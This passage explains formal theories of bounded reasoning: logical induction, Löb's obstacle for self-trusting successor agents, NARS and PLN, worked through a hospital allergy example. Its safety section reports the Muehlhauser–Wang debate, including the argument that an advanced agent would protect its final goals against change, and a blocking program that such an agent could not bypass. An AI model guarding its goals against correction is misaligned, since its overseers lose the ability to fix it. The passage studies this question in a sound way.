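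The agent spends its effort on whatever sentences its traders mention, even if a doctor needs one particular answer within a minute. It also has no rule for using its credences to choose actions. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality that covers the choice of actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts their rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards predicted. It then learns, for example, to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payout.

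Like logical induction, this theory describes behaviour in the long run. It also assumes that the agent can experiment safely. For example, the agent would test a hypothesis that recommends penicillin for patients with reported allergies, and some of those patients might die.

### Löb's theorem and the choice of a successor

An agent that can reason about mathematics can also reason about itself. It may need to decide whether to rely on conclusions it will reach later, or to let a new version of itself take over. If it acts only on proofs, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes either choice hard to justify.

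The notation □φ means "Peano arithmetic proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if □φ then φ", it also proves φ. So Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a proof of φ would be reliable unless it can also prove φ. The theorem's proof can itself be formalized in Peano arithmetic.

1. By a method of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if □ψ then φ".
2. If arithmetic proves ψ, it proves "if □ψ then φ". It can also check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. Hence □ψ implies □φ.
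3. By assumption, □φ implies φ. Hence □ψ implies φ.
4. Line 3 is equivalent to ψ, so arithmetic has now proved ψ.
5. It can check that proof, which gives □ψ, and by line 3 it follows that φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", "if □φ then φ" means that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose that a hospital program may act only if it can prove in arithmetic that the result is safe. It is deciding whether to install an updated version, which will treat tomorrow's patients under the same rule. The program can prove that the new version will prescribe a treatment only if there is a proof in arithmetic that the treatment is safe. To approve the update, it must also prove that those treatments are safe. For each treatment t, it needs the step "if there is a proof in arithmetic that t is safe,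 then t is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this step only for treatments that it can already prove to be safe. It would therefore have to work through the new version's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of delegating them.

Adding the axiom "whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true" gives the old program a stronger system, in which it can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor lacks the axiom, so it can approve only a successor with an even weaker system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Agents that avoid it and can approve successors as capable as themselves are called tiling agents.

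### How a logical inductor trusts its later credences

A logical inductor can express trust as a credence and does not have to prove that its later conclusions will be right. Roughly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

credence now in φ, given that the later credence in φ is above p, is at least about p.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its credence in φ will later be above 0.95. Then its credence that both this will happen and φ is true must be at least about 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. Its present credence in φ also comes to match its expected future credence. If it thinks its future credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, its credence today should be about 0.6. As with the other theorems, these relations hold more and more closely over time, for sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate.

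The result holds only if the threshold in "above p" is slightly blurred. Let φ be the sentence "my later credence in φ will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the agent should not trust that credence. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The agent then trusts its later self in ordinary cases without having to trust its later credence in sentences like φ.

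The agent can also handle a similar sentence about its credence today. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.80. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower and sell if it were clearly higher, so the price settles so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Priest called the liar sentence both true and false, but a logical inductor only has to give its version a credence.

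The self-trust theorem covers a narrower case than the hospital's because it concerns the later credences of the same algorithm, and a new version might use a different algorithm. It also gives no rule for deciding whether to install the new version.

### Tiling agents that tolerate contradictions

In 2015, a contributor to an online research forum proposed avoiding the obstacle by having the agent use a version of arithmetic built on LP, a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false. This arithmetic can prove that its own theorems are true without proving every sentence. The old program can approve an update if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true.

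This arithmetic proves that each sentence is true if it is provable, but it does not prove every sentence, so Löb's theorem must fail in it. A reader asked which step of Löb's argument fails, and the proposal's author had no definite answer. The failing step may be modus ponens, because LP's material conditional does not obey it. A designer can add a conditional that does, but has to avoid Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C, then she has diabetes". C implies that if C, she has diabetes. If the logic's rules let us shorten "if C, then if C, she has diabetes" to "if C, she has diabetes", we have proved C, and modus ponens then proves that she has diabetes. This argument uses no negation, so tolerating contradictions does not block it. The author thought it more likely that sentences such as ψ, on which Löb's argument depends, behave differently in LP.

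Critics of the proposal also asked when a proof that an action will achieve the goal guarantees that it will. The procrastination paradox shows why a system that trusts its own proofs needs an answer. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Today's agent proves that tomorrow's agent will make sure this happens, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, as does every later one, so the button is never pressed even though each agent has a proof that it will be.

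A further danger with LP is that the agent might prove both that an action achieves its goal and that it does not. The author suggested that the agent could respond when it noticed the contradiction. A critic replied that the agent acts once it has a proof that the action works, and is not designed to look for a proof of the opposite. A designer could require that the action *consistently* achieves the goal, but the critic suspected that this is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic and would bring back many of the old difficulties.

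The author thought the stricter condition might work because it requires only that "the action achieves the goal" has the value True and not Both. The old program would not need this condition to endorse the new version's proofs, and most of the arithmetic that matters would be consistent anyway. The author also thought the condition should be compulsory, because an agent without it would take actions that it could prove would fail.

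This answer explains what the condition means but not how the agent could check it. To know that a sentence is True and not Both, the agent would have to know that no proof of its negation exists, and a search for such a proof may never end. The agent could search only for proofs up to a certain length, but then it might miss a contradiction. A logical inductor does not need a definite verdict, but it has only a credence that its later conclusions are right.

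### Proofs and beliefs about the proof system

Another contributor argued that the obstacle comes from confusing what an agent can prove with what it believes about its proof system. No agent can prove that its own system is reliable, but any agent that acts on proofs already assumes it is, just as people rely on their own reasoning without first proving it sound. If an agent trusts its own proofs, it should also trust a successor's proofs in the same system.

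A critic asked where this belief enters the agent's design. If the agent adds the axiom "the old system is reliable", it gets a stronger system that can prove the old one reliable but not itself. If the axiom also covers the new system, that system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If the belief is not an axiom, the agent reasons as before and still cannot prove that its successor will act safely.

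The defender answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in the old system. This is right when the old program receives the proofs, because it can check each one mechanically before using its conclusion. But the hospital program has to decide about the update today, before tomorrow's proofs exist.

The hospital could add a rule that the program should install any version that acts only on proofs in arithmetic. The program could then update itself, but only because its designers had already judged arithmetic reliable. The rule would not help with a version that used a different system.

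A logical inductor can form its own view of whether an unfamiliar system is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the system is consistent, the agent's credence that it has no proof of a contradiction below a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function of the day. If an efficient program generates a series of inconsistent systems, the agent learns to doubt the consistency of each one by the day it appears, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to find. But a consistent system can still prove false statements. For instance, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent produces another consistent system. Confidence that the new version's system is consistent is therefore not enough to conclude that the treatments the new version approves are safe.

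## NARS, a reasoning system built for insufficient knowledge and resources

A logical inductor needs a consistent source of theorems, and its credences become reasonable in the long run. A hospital agent has to answer sooner, using sources that contradict one another. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has been developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for such conditions since the early 1990s. NARS answers from the evidence it can consider in the time available, and later evidence can change any answer. It is called non-axiomatic because none of its beliefs about the world has the permanent status of an axiom.

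### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system adapts, in his sense, if it uses its past experience to guide its reasoning. Its knowledge and resources are insufficient if it meets three conditions:

- **Finite:** it has a fixed amount of processing power and storage.
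- **Real-time:** every task has a time limit, and new tasks can arrive while the system is busy.
- **Open:** it accepts any information or question that its language can express, including claims that contradict what it already believes.

The hospital agent is in this position. An AGM agent is not, because it already believes every consequence of its beliefs.

The definition describes how a system works but does not require any level of performance. A program could meet all three conditions, adapt to its experience, and still give poor answers. So meeting the definition does not by itself show that NARS is a good design, and the case for it depends on its rules.

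### Truth as a summary of experience

In classical logic, a sentence is true or false according to a model, which is a complete and consistent description of some situation. Wang objects that an agent in an open environment has no such description, only the information its sources have sent. NARS therefore defines the truth value of a statement as a measure of the evidence for and against it in the system's own experience. The value for "she is allergic" may change with new evidence even if nothing about the patient does. Belnap's "told true" was a similar idea, but NARS also measures the amount of evidence.

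The basic sentence of Narsese, the system's language, is "S → P", which roughly means that S is a kind of P. Evidence for or against a sentence such as "bats are a kind of bird" can come from instances or from properties. A known bat that is also a known bird would count in favour, and a bat that is not a bird counts against. Properties of birds that bats share, such as flying, count in favour, and those that bats lack, such as laying eggs, count against.

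The numbers do not have to come from actual counting. A doctor who enters a belief with a strength of nine pieces of evidence means that she holds it as firmly as if she had made nine ideal observations.

### Frequency and confidence

Let w be the total amount of evidence about a statement and w+ the amount in its favour. The truth value is a pair of numbers:

- frequency f = w+ / w
- confidence c = w / (w + k)

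Here k is a positive constant, which Wang usually sets to 1. It represents the amount of new evidence the system expects in the "near future". Confidence is then the evidence the system already has as a share of all the evidence it expects to have by that time. Confidence starts at 0 and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates.

If the next k units of evidence are all negative, the frequency will fall to w+ / (w + k). If they are all positive, it will rise to (w+ + k) / (w + k). Wang calls the range between these values the frequency interval, and its width is 1 − c.

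To choose between options, the system needs a single number. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses the midpoint of the interval, which he calls the expectation:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w+ + k/2) / (w + k).

With k = 1 and each report counting as one piece of evidence, the hospital's four reports change the value for "she is allergic" as follows.

| Reports so far | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency interval | Expectation |
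|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Two yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Three yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.88 |
| Three yes, one no | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 |

The denial lowers the frequency but raises the confidence, because confidence measures how stable the frequency is, not how likely it is to be correct, and a fifth report will move the frequency less than the fourth did. The interval from 0.6 to 0.8 is the range within which the frequency must stay after one more report. Unlike a statistician's confidence interval, it isn't meant to contain a true value.

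Frequency and confidence together distinguish states of evidence that a single credence of 0.5 would represent identically. Two reports for a statement and two against it give a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8. After thousands of tosses of a fair coin, the statement that it lands heads has a frequency of about 0.5 and a confidence close to 1. A statement with no evidence for or against it has a confidence of 0 and no defined frequency.

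But 0.75 is the share of reports that favour an allergy, not the chance that the patient has one. Reports that are right 80% of the time produce the same value as guesses unless someone gives the guesses less weight.

### Revision, choice and double counting

NARS uses its revision rule when two bodies of evidence bear on the same statement. It converts each confidence c into an amount of evidence, w = kc / (1 − c), adds the amounts, and converts the total back. In Wang's example, nine black crows out of ten give a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11, and three out of four give 3/4 and 4/5. Together they make twelve out of fourteen, so the revised values are 6/7 and 14/15. The revised frequency is closer to the one based on more evidence, and the result does not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives.

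The calculation is wrong if the two bodies of evidence overlap. Suppose the hospital's first report states that the patient reacted badly to penicillin. The agent infers from it that she is allergic, and later reaches the same conclusion from the same report through a different chain of inferences. If the agent added the evidence from both inferences together, it would count one observation twice, and by repeating the process it could become almost certain without learning anything new.

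*Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) uses stamps to prevent this. Each sentence that enters the system gets a serial number, and each conclusion carries the numbers of the inputs behind it. The system will not revise two beliefs, or use them as joint premises, if their stamps share a number. When two values for the same statement rest on overlapping evidence, the choice rule keeps the one with the higher confidence. When the system chooses between different statements, such as two candidate diagnoses, it picks the one with the higher expectation.

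A stamp has a maximum length, so a belief that depends on many inputs loses some of its serial numbers, and the system may then miss an overlap in evidence. Wang accepts this as unavoidable with limited memory. A more serious problem is that stamps don't show whether inputs share a source outside the system. If three doctors copied the allergy from one old file, their reports get separate serial numbers, and NARS counts them as three pieces of evidence. Without the copies, there would be one report on each side, giving a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.67. A probabilistic agent can at least include the possibility of copying in its model.

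### Deduction and weaker inferences

The deduction rule takes "M is a kind of P", with values f₁ and c₁, and "S is a kind of M", with f₂ and c₂. It concludes that S is a kind of P, with

f = f₁ × f₂ and c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂.

NARS treats "if … then" statements in the same way. Suppose the rule "if she is allergic, give drug X" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. If the allergy has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8, the agent concludes that she gets drug X with a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54. Each further step multiplies the confidence by more numbers below 1, so long chains of reasoning lead to conclusions with little confidence.

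Two other rules, induction and abduction, produce guesses. Induction infers from "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" that birds are black. Abduction might infer from "people with this allergy get rashes" and "she has a rash" that she is allergic. With k = 1, a single inference by either rule has a confidence of at most 0.5, the same as one observation. If both premises about the rash have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the guess counts as 0.81 of an observation, and revision can combine it with other evidence that she is allergic. However, abduction doesn't account for how often people without the allergy get rashes, which a doctor would want to know before giving the rash any weight.

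The deduction rule has a similar weakness. Even if cats are not a kind of black thing, a particular cat may be black, so Wang designed the rule to give a conclusion no confidence when a premise is negative. When a premise's frequency is between 0 and 1, a lower frequency also lowers the conclusion's confidence. Suppose a very large record shows that one patient in ten is allergic. From "patients are allergic", with a frequency of 0.1, the agent infers that this patient is allergic with a frequency of 0.1 and a confidence of about 0.1, which carries only as much weight as a ninth of a report. Adding this conclusion to the four reports lowers the expectation of an allergy from 0.70 to 0.69.

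If the hospital had stored the same record as "patients are not allergic", with a frequency of 0.9, the conclusion would have a confidence of about 0.9, equivalent to nine reports, and the expectation of an allergy would fall to about 0.31. The two wordings express the same statistic, and a probability function would give the same result for both.

### How a contradiction stays local

Contradictory beliefs do not cause explosion in NARS. A report that the patient is allergic and a report that she is not are evidence for and against the same statement, and revision combines them into a frequency between 0 and 1. The inference rules also require two premises to share a term, so the allergy reports cannot combine with unrelated beliefs to produce a conclusion about diabetes. The conflict still lowers the frequency and confidence of conclusions that depend on the allergy.

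The answers below assume that both prescribing rules have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and that the fact about the ward counts as one report. The agent gets the value for "she is not allergic" by swapping the positive and negative evidence.

| Question | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she allergic? | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Does she get X? | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
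| Does she get Y? | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Is the ward on the third floor? | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Does she have diabetes? | None | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent prefers X to Y, reports the strength of the evidence for each, and distinguishes the conflict about the allergy from its ignorance about diabetes. This is close to the nurse's view. Although nobody disputes the floor, its expectation is hardly higher than the allergy's. The hospital could correct that by entering the fact with a higher confidence.

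"X or Y" is harder for NARS to derive, although it follows in classical logic from the two prescribing rules. NARS cannot combine its conclusions about X and Y because both depend on the same four reports, so their stamps overlap. This restriction is meant to prevent double counting, but combining the conclusions would be harmless here.

NARS can handle conflicts between beliefs only when those beliefs are based on evidence. Wang reserves a confidence of 1 for definitions and other conventions, which evidence cannot change. If two definitions disagree, the revision formula divides zero by zero, and the system can infer nothing from the pair.

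### Priorities, memory and forgetting

The rules determine what follows from two premises but not which premises to use. An active-logic agent applies every rule to all its beliefs at every step. NARS lacks the resources to do this, so it ranks its tasks and beliefs by priority. It is more likely to select important and relevant items, and it adjusts their priorities according to how useful they prove. The time it gives each task depends on how many others are waiting.

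Questions help direct the search. If a doctor asks whether the patient gets X, the agent can work backwards from the prescribing rule and derive the question of whether she is allergic. It then looks for evidence about the allergy and uses what it finds to answer the doctor's question.

The system reports the best answer it has found so far, which for a yes-or-no question is the one with the highest confidence. It might find the denial first and answer that the patient is not allergic, with a confidence of 0.5. A moment later, it may have considered all four reports and replace that answer with one that has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Waiting gives the doctor an answer based on more evidence, though not always one closer to the truth. A doctor who acts on the first answer might give the patient penicillin, so the program needs a way to judge the value of waiting.

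Memory is limited too, so NARS forgets some of its experience and ignores some of what it keeps. Its confidence in a belief can therefore fall when it loses access to the evidence. This is Cherniak's trade-off again, and NARS uses priorities to choose what to lose. Priorities learned from past usefulness suit common problems better than rare ones. For example, a belief about an allergy that has not mattered for ten years may have a very low priority when it becomes critical.

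### Wang's argument against Bayesianism

Wang denies that NARS is an approximation of probability theory that needs less computation. In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) argues that a single probability for each belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs. He gave the argument in more detail in a 1993 conference paper, *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*. He uses "the Bayesian approach" to mean a system that represents its knowledge as one probability distribution and learns by conditionalisation.

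Before such a system starts, someone has to choose its initial credences using background knowledge, such as statistics and expert estimates. Wang calls this knowledge the implicit condition of the distribution. The system can later conditionalise on a piece of evidence E, but only if E meets three requirements:

- E is a definite statement and not merely a probability.
- E is already among the propositions to which the system assigns credences.
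- The system's credence in E is above 0.

Background knowledge doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. The statistic that about one patient in ten is allergic can shape the initial credences even if it is not one of the system's propositions. If the same statistic arrives after those credences are set, the system may have no way to learn it.

Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, relaxes the first requirement. If new information puts the credence in A at m, the agent adopts

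new Cr(B) = Cr(B | A) × m + Cr(B | not-A) × (1 − m)

for every other proposition B. But the new value m completely replaces the old credence in A. Wang calls this updating, and he reserves "revision" for combining old and new evidence.

An agent's credence alone does not determine how the agent should revise it when new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that a new patient is allergic, and then learns of a study in which 30 of 100 patients were allergic. If the 0.1 came from 2 allergic patients out of 20, the pooled rate is 32/120, or about 0.27. If it came from 2,000 out of 20,000, the pooled rate is 2,030/20,100, or about 0.10. The agent therefore also needs to know how many patients its credence was based on, and whether any of them were in the new study.

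### Replies from probability theory

Kyburg (2015), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, points out that even the founders of classical statistics accepted the use of Bayes' theorem where exact prior knowledge exists. The disagreement is about agents without such knowledge, and probabilists have several ways to represent what these agents don't know.

A Bayesian can store a distribution over the unknown rate of allergies instead of a single credence of 0.1. A beta distribution does this with two positive numbers, α and β, which behave like counts of past cases for and against. Its mean is α / (α + β), and each new case adds 1 to one of the counts. An agent with α = 2 and β = 18 and an agent with α = 2,000 and β = 18,000 both expect a rate of 0.1. After the new study, conditionalisation changes their expected rates to 0.27 and 0.10 respectively, the same as the pooled rates.

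NARS's expectation is the mean of a beta distribution that starts with α and β both equal to k/2. In the hospital example, α and β start at 0.5, the reports raise them to 3.5 and 1.5, and the mean is 0.7.

Wang acknowledges the resemblance but objects that a distribution over rates assumes there is a real rate to discover, whereas in an open environment the frequency may never settle. Bruno de Finetti had already shown how a Bayesian can avoid this assumption. If an agent thinks the order of an unlimited series of observations doesn't matter, its credences work as if there were an unknown rate, whether or not it believes in one. Order would matter in an environment that keeps changing, but NARS has the same problem, because its revision rule also ignores order, giving old evidence the same weight as new.

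Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability is even closer to NARS. It gives each event a lower and an upper probability, which are limits on the bets a rational person would accept. After m successes in n independent trials with a constant chance of success, one of Walley's models gives a lower probability of m / (n + s) and an upper probability of (m + s) / (n + s), where s is a constant. When s = k, these are the bounds of the frequency interval, so the hospital's reports again give 0.6 to 0.8. Wang accepts that the two theories lead to the same decisions where both apply. He thinks they differ mainly in the scope of their inferences, since Walley mostly works within one distribution, while each NARS belief has its own body of evidence.

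Hierarchical models address the complaint about background knowledge more directly, because they let the agent learn some of that knowledge. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic, and the hospital doesn't know whether its reports are right 80% or 60% of the time, so it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. After the four reports, three for an allergy and one against, the agent's credence in an allergy is about 0.32. Its credence that the reports are right 80% of the time has fallen to about 0.27, because conflicting reports of an uncommon allergy make it more likely that the sources are unreliable. The agent has used ordinary conditionalisation to revise an assumption behind its credences.

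Wang objects that such layers never end, because uncertainty about a probability calls for uncertainty about that uncertainty, and so on. In practice, a designer stops at some level and fixes the remaining numbers, as Wang does with k.

These replies show that a Bayesian agent can represent how much evidence it has, but they are less helpful when its model left out a proposition. If a doctor reports a previously undescribed kind of drug reaction, NARS can accept the new term and start collecting evidence about it. A programmer can extend a Bayesian model too, but conditionalisation provides no rule for redistributing the credences. NARS also needs little computation at each step, since revising a belief takes a few multiplications, while exact inference in a Bayesian network can be intractable.

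Because NARS evaluates each belief separately, its expectations can be incoherent. Wang chose the expectation formula partly so that the expectations of a statement and its negation always add up to 1, which avoids a Dutch book on that pair. But if the agent knows nothing about a patient's blood group, each of O, A, B and AB has an expectation of 0.5. An agent that had to bet at those prices would pay 2 for four bets that together return 1.

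### The Linda problem and Wason's cards

*NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* supports the design with some well-known results from psychology that, it argues, NARS can explain and traditional standards of rationality cannot. One result comes from a problem about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares deeply about social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This violates the probability axioms, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

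Wang's definition of evidence can produce the same ranking, because shared properties count as evidence. Suppose an agent knows four typical properties of bank tellers and four of feminists. Linda has one of the bank teller properties and all four of the feminist ones. In Narsese, "feminist bank teller" initially has all eight properties, and Linda has five of them. With k = 1, "Linda is a bank teller" has a frequency of 0.25 and an expectation of 0.30, while "Linda is a feminist bank teller" has a frequency of about 0.63 and an expectation of about 0.61.

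This is a plausible account of what people do, since they may take the question to be how well Linda fits each description. It is a less convincing defence of their answer. Wang describes the expectation as a betting price, and an agent with these prices would buy a bet on "feminist bank teller" for 0.61 and sell one on "bank teller" for 0.30. If the first bet pays out, the second does too, so the agent loses at least 0.31 whatever Linda's job is.

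In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

In NARS, a vowel paired with an even number is positive evidence for the rule, so turning over the 4 might be informative. This makes sense for a generalisation about an open-ended world, where no one can check every case. But turning over the 7 might reveal negative evidence, so by the same definition people have at least as much reason to choose the 7, which they usually ignore. Explaining why they ignore it requires a further assumption about attention or priorities. Wason's task also involves only four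 cards, so the available knowledge is enough to settle the question.

In 1994, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater gave a Bayesian explanation of the common choices. It says that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative, assuming the properties in the rule are rare. Both this explanation and NARS fit the choice of A and 4, so the task does little to support one over the other.

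### Implementations and applications

NARS exists as working software, including OpenNARS, an open-source version that Patrick Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang described in 2016. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* also lists tests of the logic in medical diagnosis (2011), a system for detecting anomalies in smart cities with Cisco (2020), and a driver collision warning system with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2022). More recent work includes a 2024 paper on causal inference and the 2025 second edition of Wang's book on the logic.

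The projects with Cisco and NASA combined NARS with other techniques, such as deep learning. They show that engineers can fit NARS into a larger system, but even a good result would not show how much NARS contributed. The list gives no performance figures or comparisons with other programs, so it does not show how many beliefs NARS can handle or whether its priorities work well with that many. A fair test for the hospital would give NARS and a Bayesian program the same memory, deadlines and stream of reports, and compare the harm done by their prescriptions.

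### Could such a system be safe?

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang debated safety with Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Muehlhauser wanted researchers to slow down work on making AI more capable and speed up work on making it safe. Wang rejected the proposal and argued that no intelligent system, as he defines intelligence, can be guaranteed to be safe.

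His first reason was that an adaptive system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its original ones, and when knowledge and resources are limited, the new goals need not follow logically from the old. Designers could control this process only by controlling all the system's experience, which is impossible in practice. People also disagree about which goals an AI should have. Even if the goals were agreed on and fixed, a system could do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. He thought proofs would not help, because safety depends on facts about the world that a theorem cannot guarantee.

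Muehlhauser replied that an advanced agent would have a reason to protect its final goals. He drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Its lesser goals might change with experience, but they would still serve its final goals. Wang, who had argued a week earlier that a system's original goals may not remain dominant, ended the exchange without responding. The disagreement depends partly on whether the agent can recognise a threat to its goals. An agent with a reason to protect its goals may still not notice them shifting if it cannot trace all the consequences of its beliefs.

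Wang's argument from ignorance is the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. An agent that wants to help may still give penicillin to an allergic patient if it has seen only the one report that denies the allergy. A hospital could still get a limited guarantee by installing a separate program that blocks penicillin whenever any report mentions an allergy. The block would work even if the agent's goals changed, as long as the agent couldn't bypass it, but it wouldn't help a patient whose allergy nobody had recorded.

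Wang thought safety would come mainly from education, meaning control over the system's early experience. He expected researchers to learn how to educate such systems by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they would first need to know how to build one. Muehlhauser replied that much of the work, such as finding out what people value, could start without one. He also asked whether Wang would apply the same reasoning to research on making a bird flu virus more dangerous.

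Readers of the dialogue debated the comparison with children. One said that many children grow up to be awful people, and that an AI would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that restrain them. He added that if safety cannot be designed in advance, that is a reason against funding safety research, but not a reason to go ahead with building the systems. Another reader replied that most children turn out about average, and a third asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

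## Probabilistic Logic Networks and probabilities that allow contradiction

Wang designed NARS as an alternative to probability theory. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted many of NARS's features in a reasoner that would also agree with probability theory once it had plenty of evidence. He and his colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the reasoning component of OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. Several logicians have instead started with Belnap's four-valued logic and added probabilities to it. Both groups want an agent that can hold conflicting evidence without inferring every statement from it, and can still measure the evidence on each side.

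### Strength, confidence and the deduction rule

PLN gives each statement a strength, which estimates the probability that the statement is true, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence the estimate is based on. In *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, Goertzel (2021) describes the simplest version. The agent counts n⁺ pieces of evidence for a statement and n⁻ against it, then applies NARS's formulas for frequency and confidence. When two separate bodies of evidence conflict, the agent adds their counts. With NARS's constant k set to 1, the hospital's four reports give "she is allergic" a strength of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8, as in NARS. But PLN treats the 0.75 as an estimated probability, which is a stronger claim than Wang's. The earlier calculation, which allowed for how rare the allergy is and how often reports are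 wrong, gave a probability of 0.64.

Unlike NARS, PLN also gives probabilities to terms. The probability of "cat" is the chance that a randomly chosen thing is a cat, so it depends on the context. Goertzel (2024) points out in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics. An agent using PLN therefore usually has to fix a context before it can infer anything.

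The deduction rule uses these term probabilities. Let A be the patients on a ward, B the people who have had a rash while taking penicillin, and C the people who are allergic to it. Write s_AB for the share of A that belongs to B, and s_B for the probability of B. Then

s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B).

The first product covers the patients on the ward who have had the rash. The second covers the others, and its fraction is the share of people without the rash who are allergic. Suppose half the ward has had the rash, 80% of people with the rash are allergic, and one person in ten has had the rash (B) and one in ten is allergic (C). The fraction is then 0.02 / 0.9, or about 0.02, and the agent infers that about 41% of the ward is allergic.

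This calculation assumes that A and C are independent both within B and outside it. Among people who have had the rash, for example, it assumes that being on this ward makes no difference to the chance of an allergy. That would be badly wrong on a ward for glandular fever, which often causes a rash in patients taking certain penicillins even when they are not allergic. Goertzel accepts that the assumption is crude. He also gives a formula that treats concepts as spheres in a space of features, which gives 40% here, but he considers that crude too.

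The rule can also give an impossible result when its inputs conflict. If the agent's estimate of s_C came from a different study and was 0.05, the calculated share of people without the rash who are allergic would be about −0.03. No population fits those four numbers, so a program has to check that they are consistent before it applies the rule.

Term probabilities fix a weakness of NARS, whose abduction rule ignores how common a symptom is among people without the disease. PLN uses them to reverse a conditional with Bayes' rule. If 90% of allergic people get rashes, 10% of people are allergic and 30% get rashes, then 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 30% of people with rashes are allergic. If only 10% of people got rashes, 90% of those with rashes would be allergic. NARS would infer an allergy from the rash with the same frequency and confidence in both cases.

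### How closely PLN and NARS agree

In December 2024, Goertzel compared PLN and NARS in cases where the term probabilities are very uncertain. He found that the two systems often give a conclusion nearly the same power, which he defines as strength times confidence, even when the strengths and confidences they assign differ.

For deduction with no useful information about the terms, he drops the second part of PLN's formula, which leaves a strength of s_AB × s_BC. He takes the confidence to be the product of the premises' confidences. The power is then the product of the premises' two strengths and two confidences, as it is with the NARS formulas he uses.

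Dropping that part can make the estimate too low. If half the ward has had the rash and 80% of people with the rash are allergic, the shortened formula gives 40%. But if we know nothing about the people without the rash, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, even if we assume independence. The shortened formula gives the bottom of that range because it treats missing information as evidence that nobody else is allergic.

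The match also depends on the version of NARS, because Goertzel's NARS deduction rule differs from the one in Wang's later specification. For the hospital's conclusion that the patient gets X, the shortened PLN formula and Goertzel's NARS rule both give a power of 0.54, while Wang's later rule gives 0.75 × 0.54, or about 0.41. If both premises had a frequency of 0.5, the powers given by the two NARS rules would differ by a factor of four.

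For induction and abduction, Goertzel's own formulas agree only when the evidence is weak. The table assumes that both premises have strength 1 and k = 1.

| Confidence of each premise | Power in PLN | Power in NARS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

NARS never lets a single guess of this kind count for more than one observation, and the simplified PLN formula has no such limit.

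Once the agent knows the term probabilities confidently, PLN's induction and abduction become strongly Bayesian and the resemblance disappears, as in the example of the rash. Goertzel describes his comparison as qualitative and notes that a rigorous one would need extensive numerical work. Even if the systems gave a conclusion equal power, their advice could differ. A strength of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.5 (a little evidence, nearly all of it favourable) has the same power as a strength of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.9 (a lot of evidence, evenly split).

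### P-bits and OpenCog's shared memory

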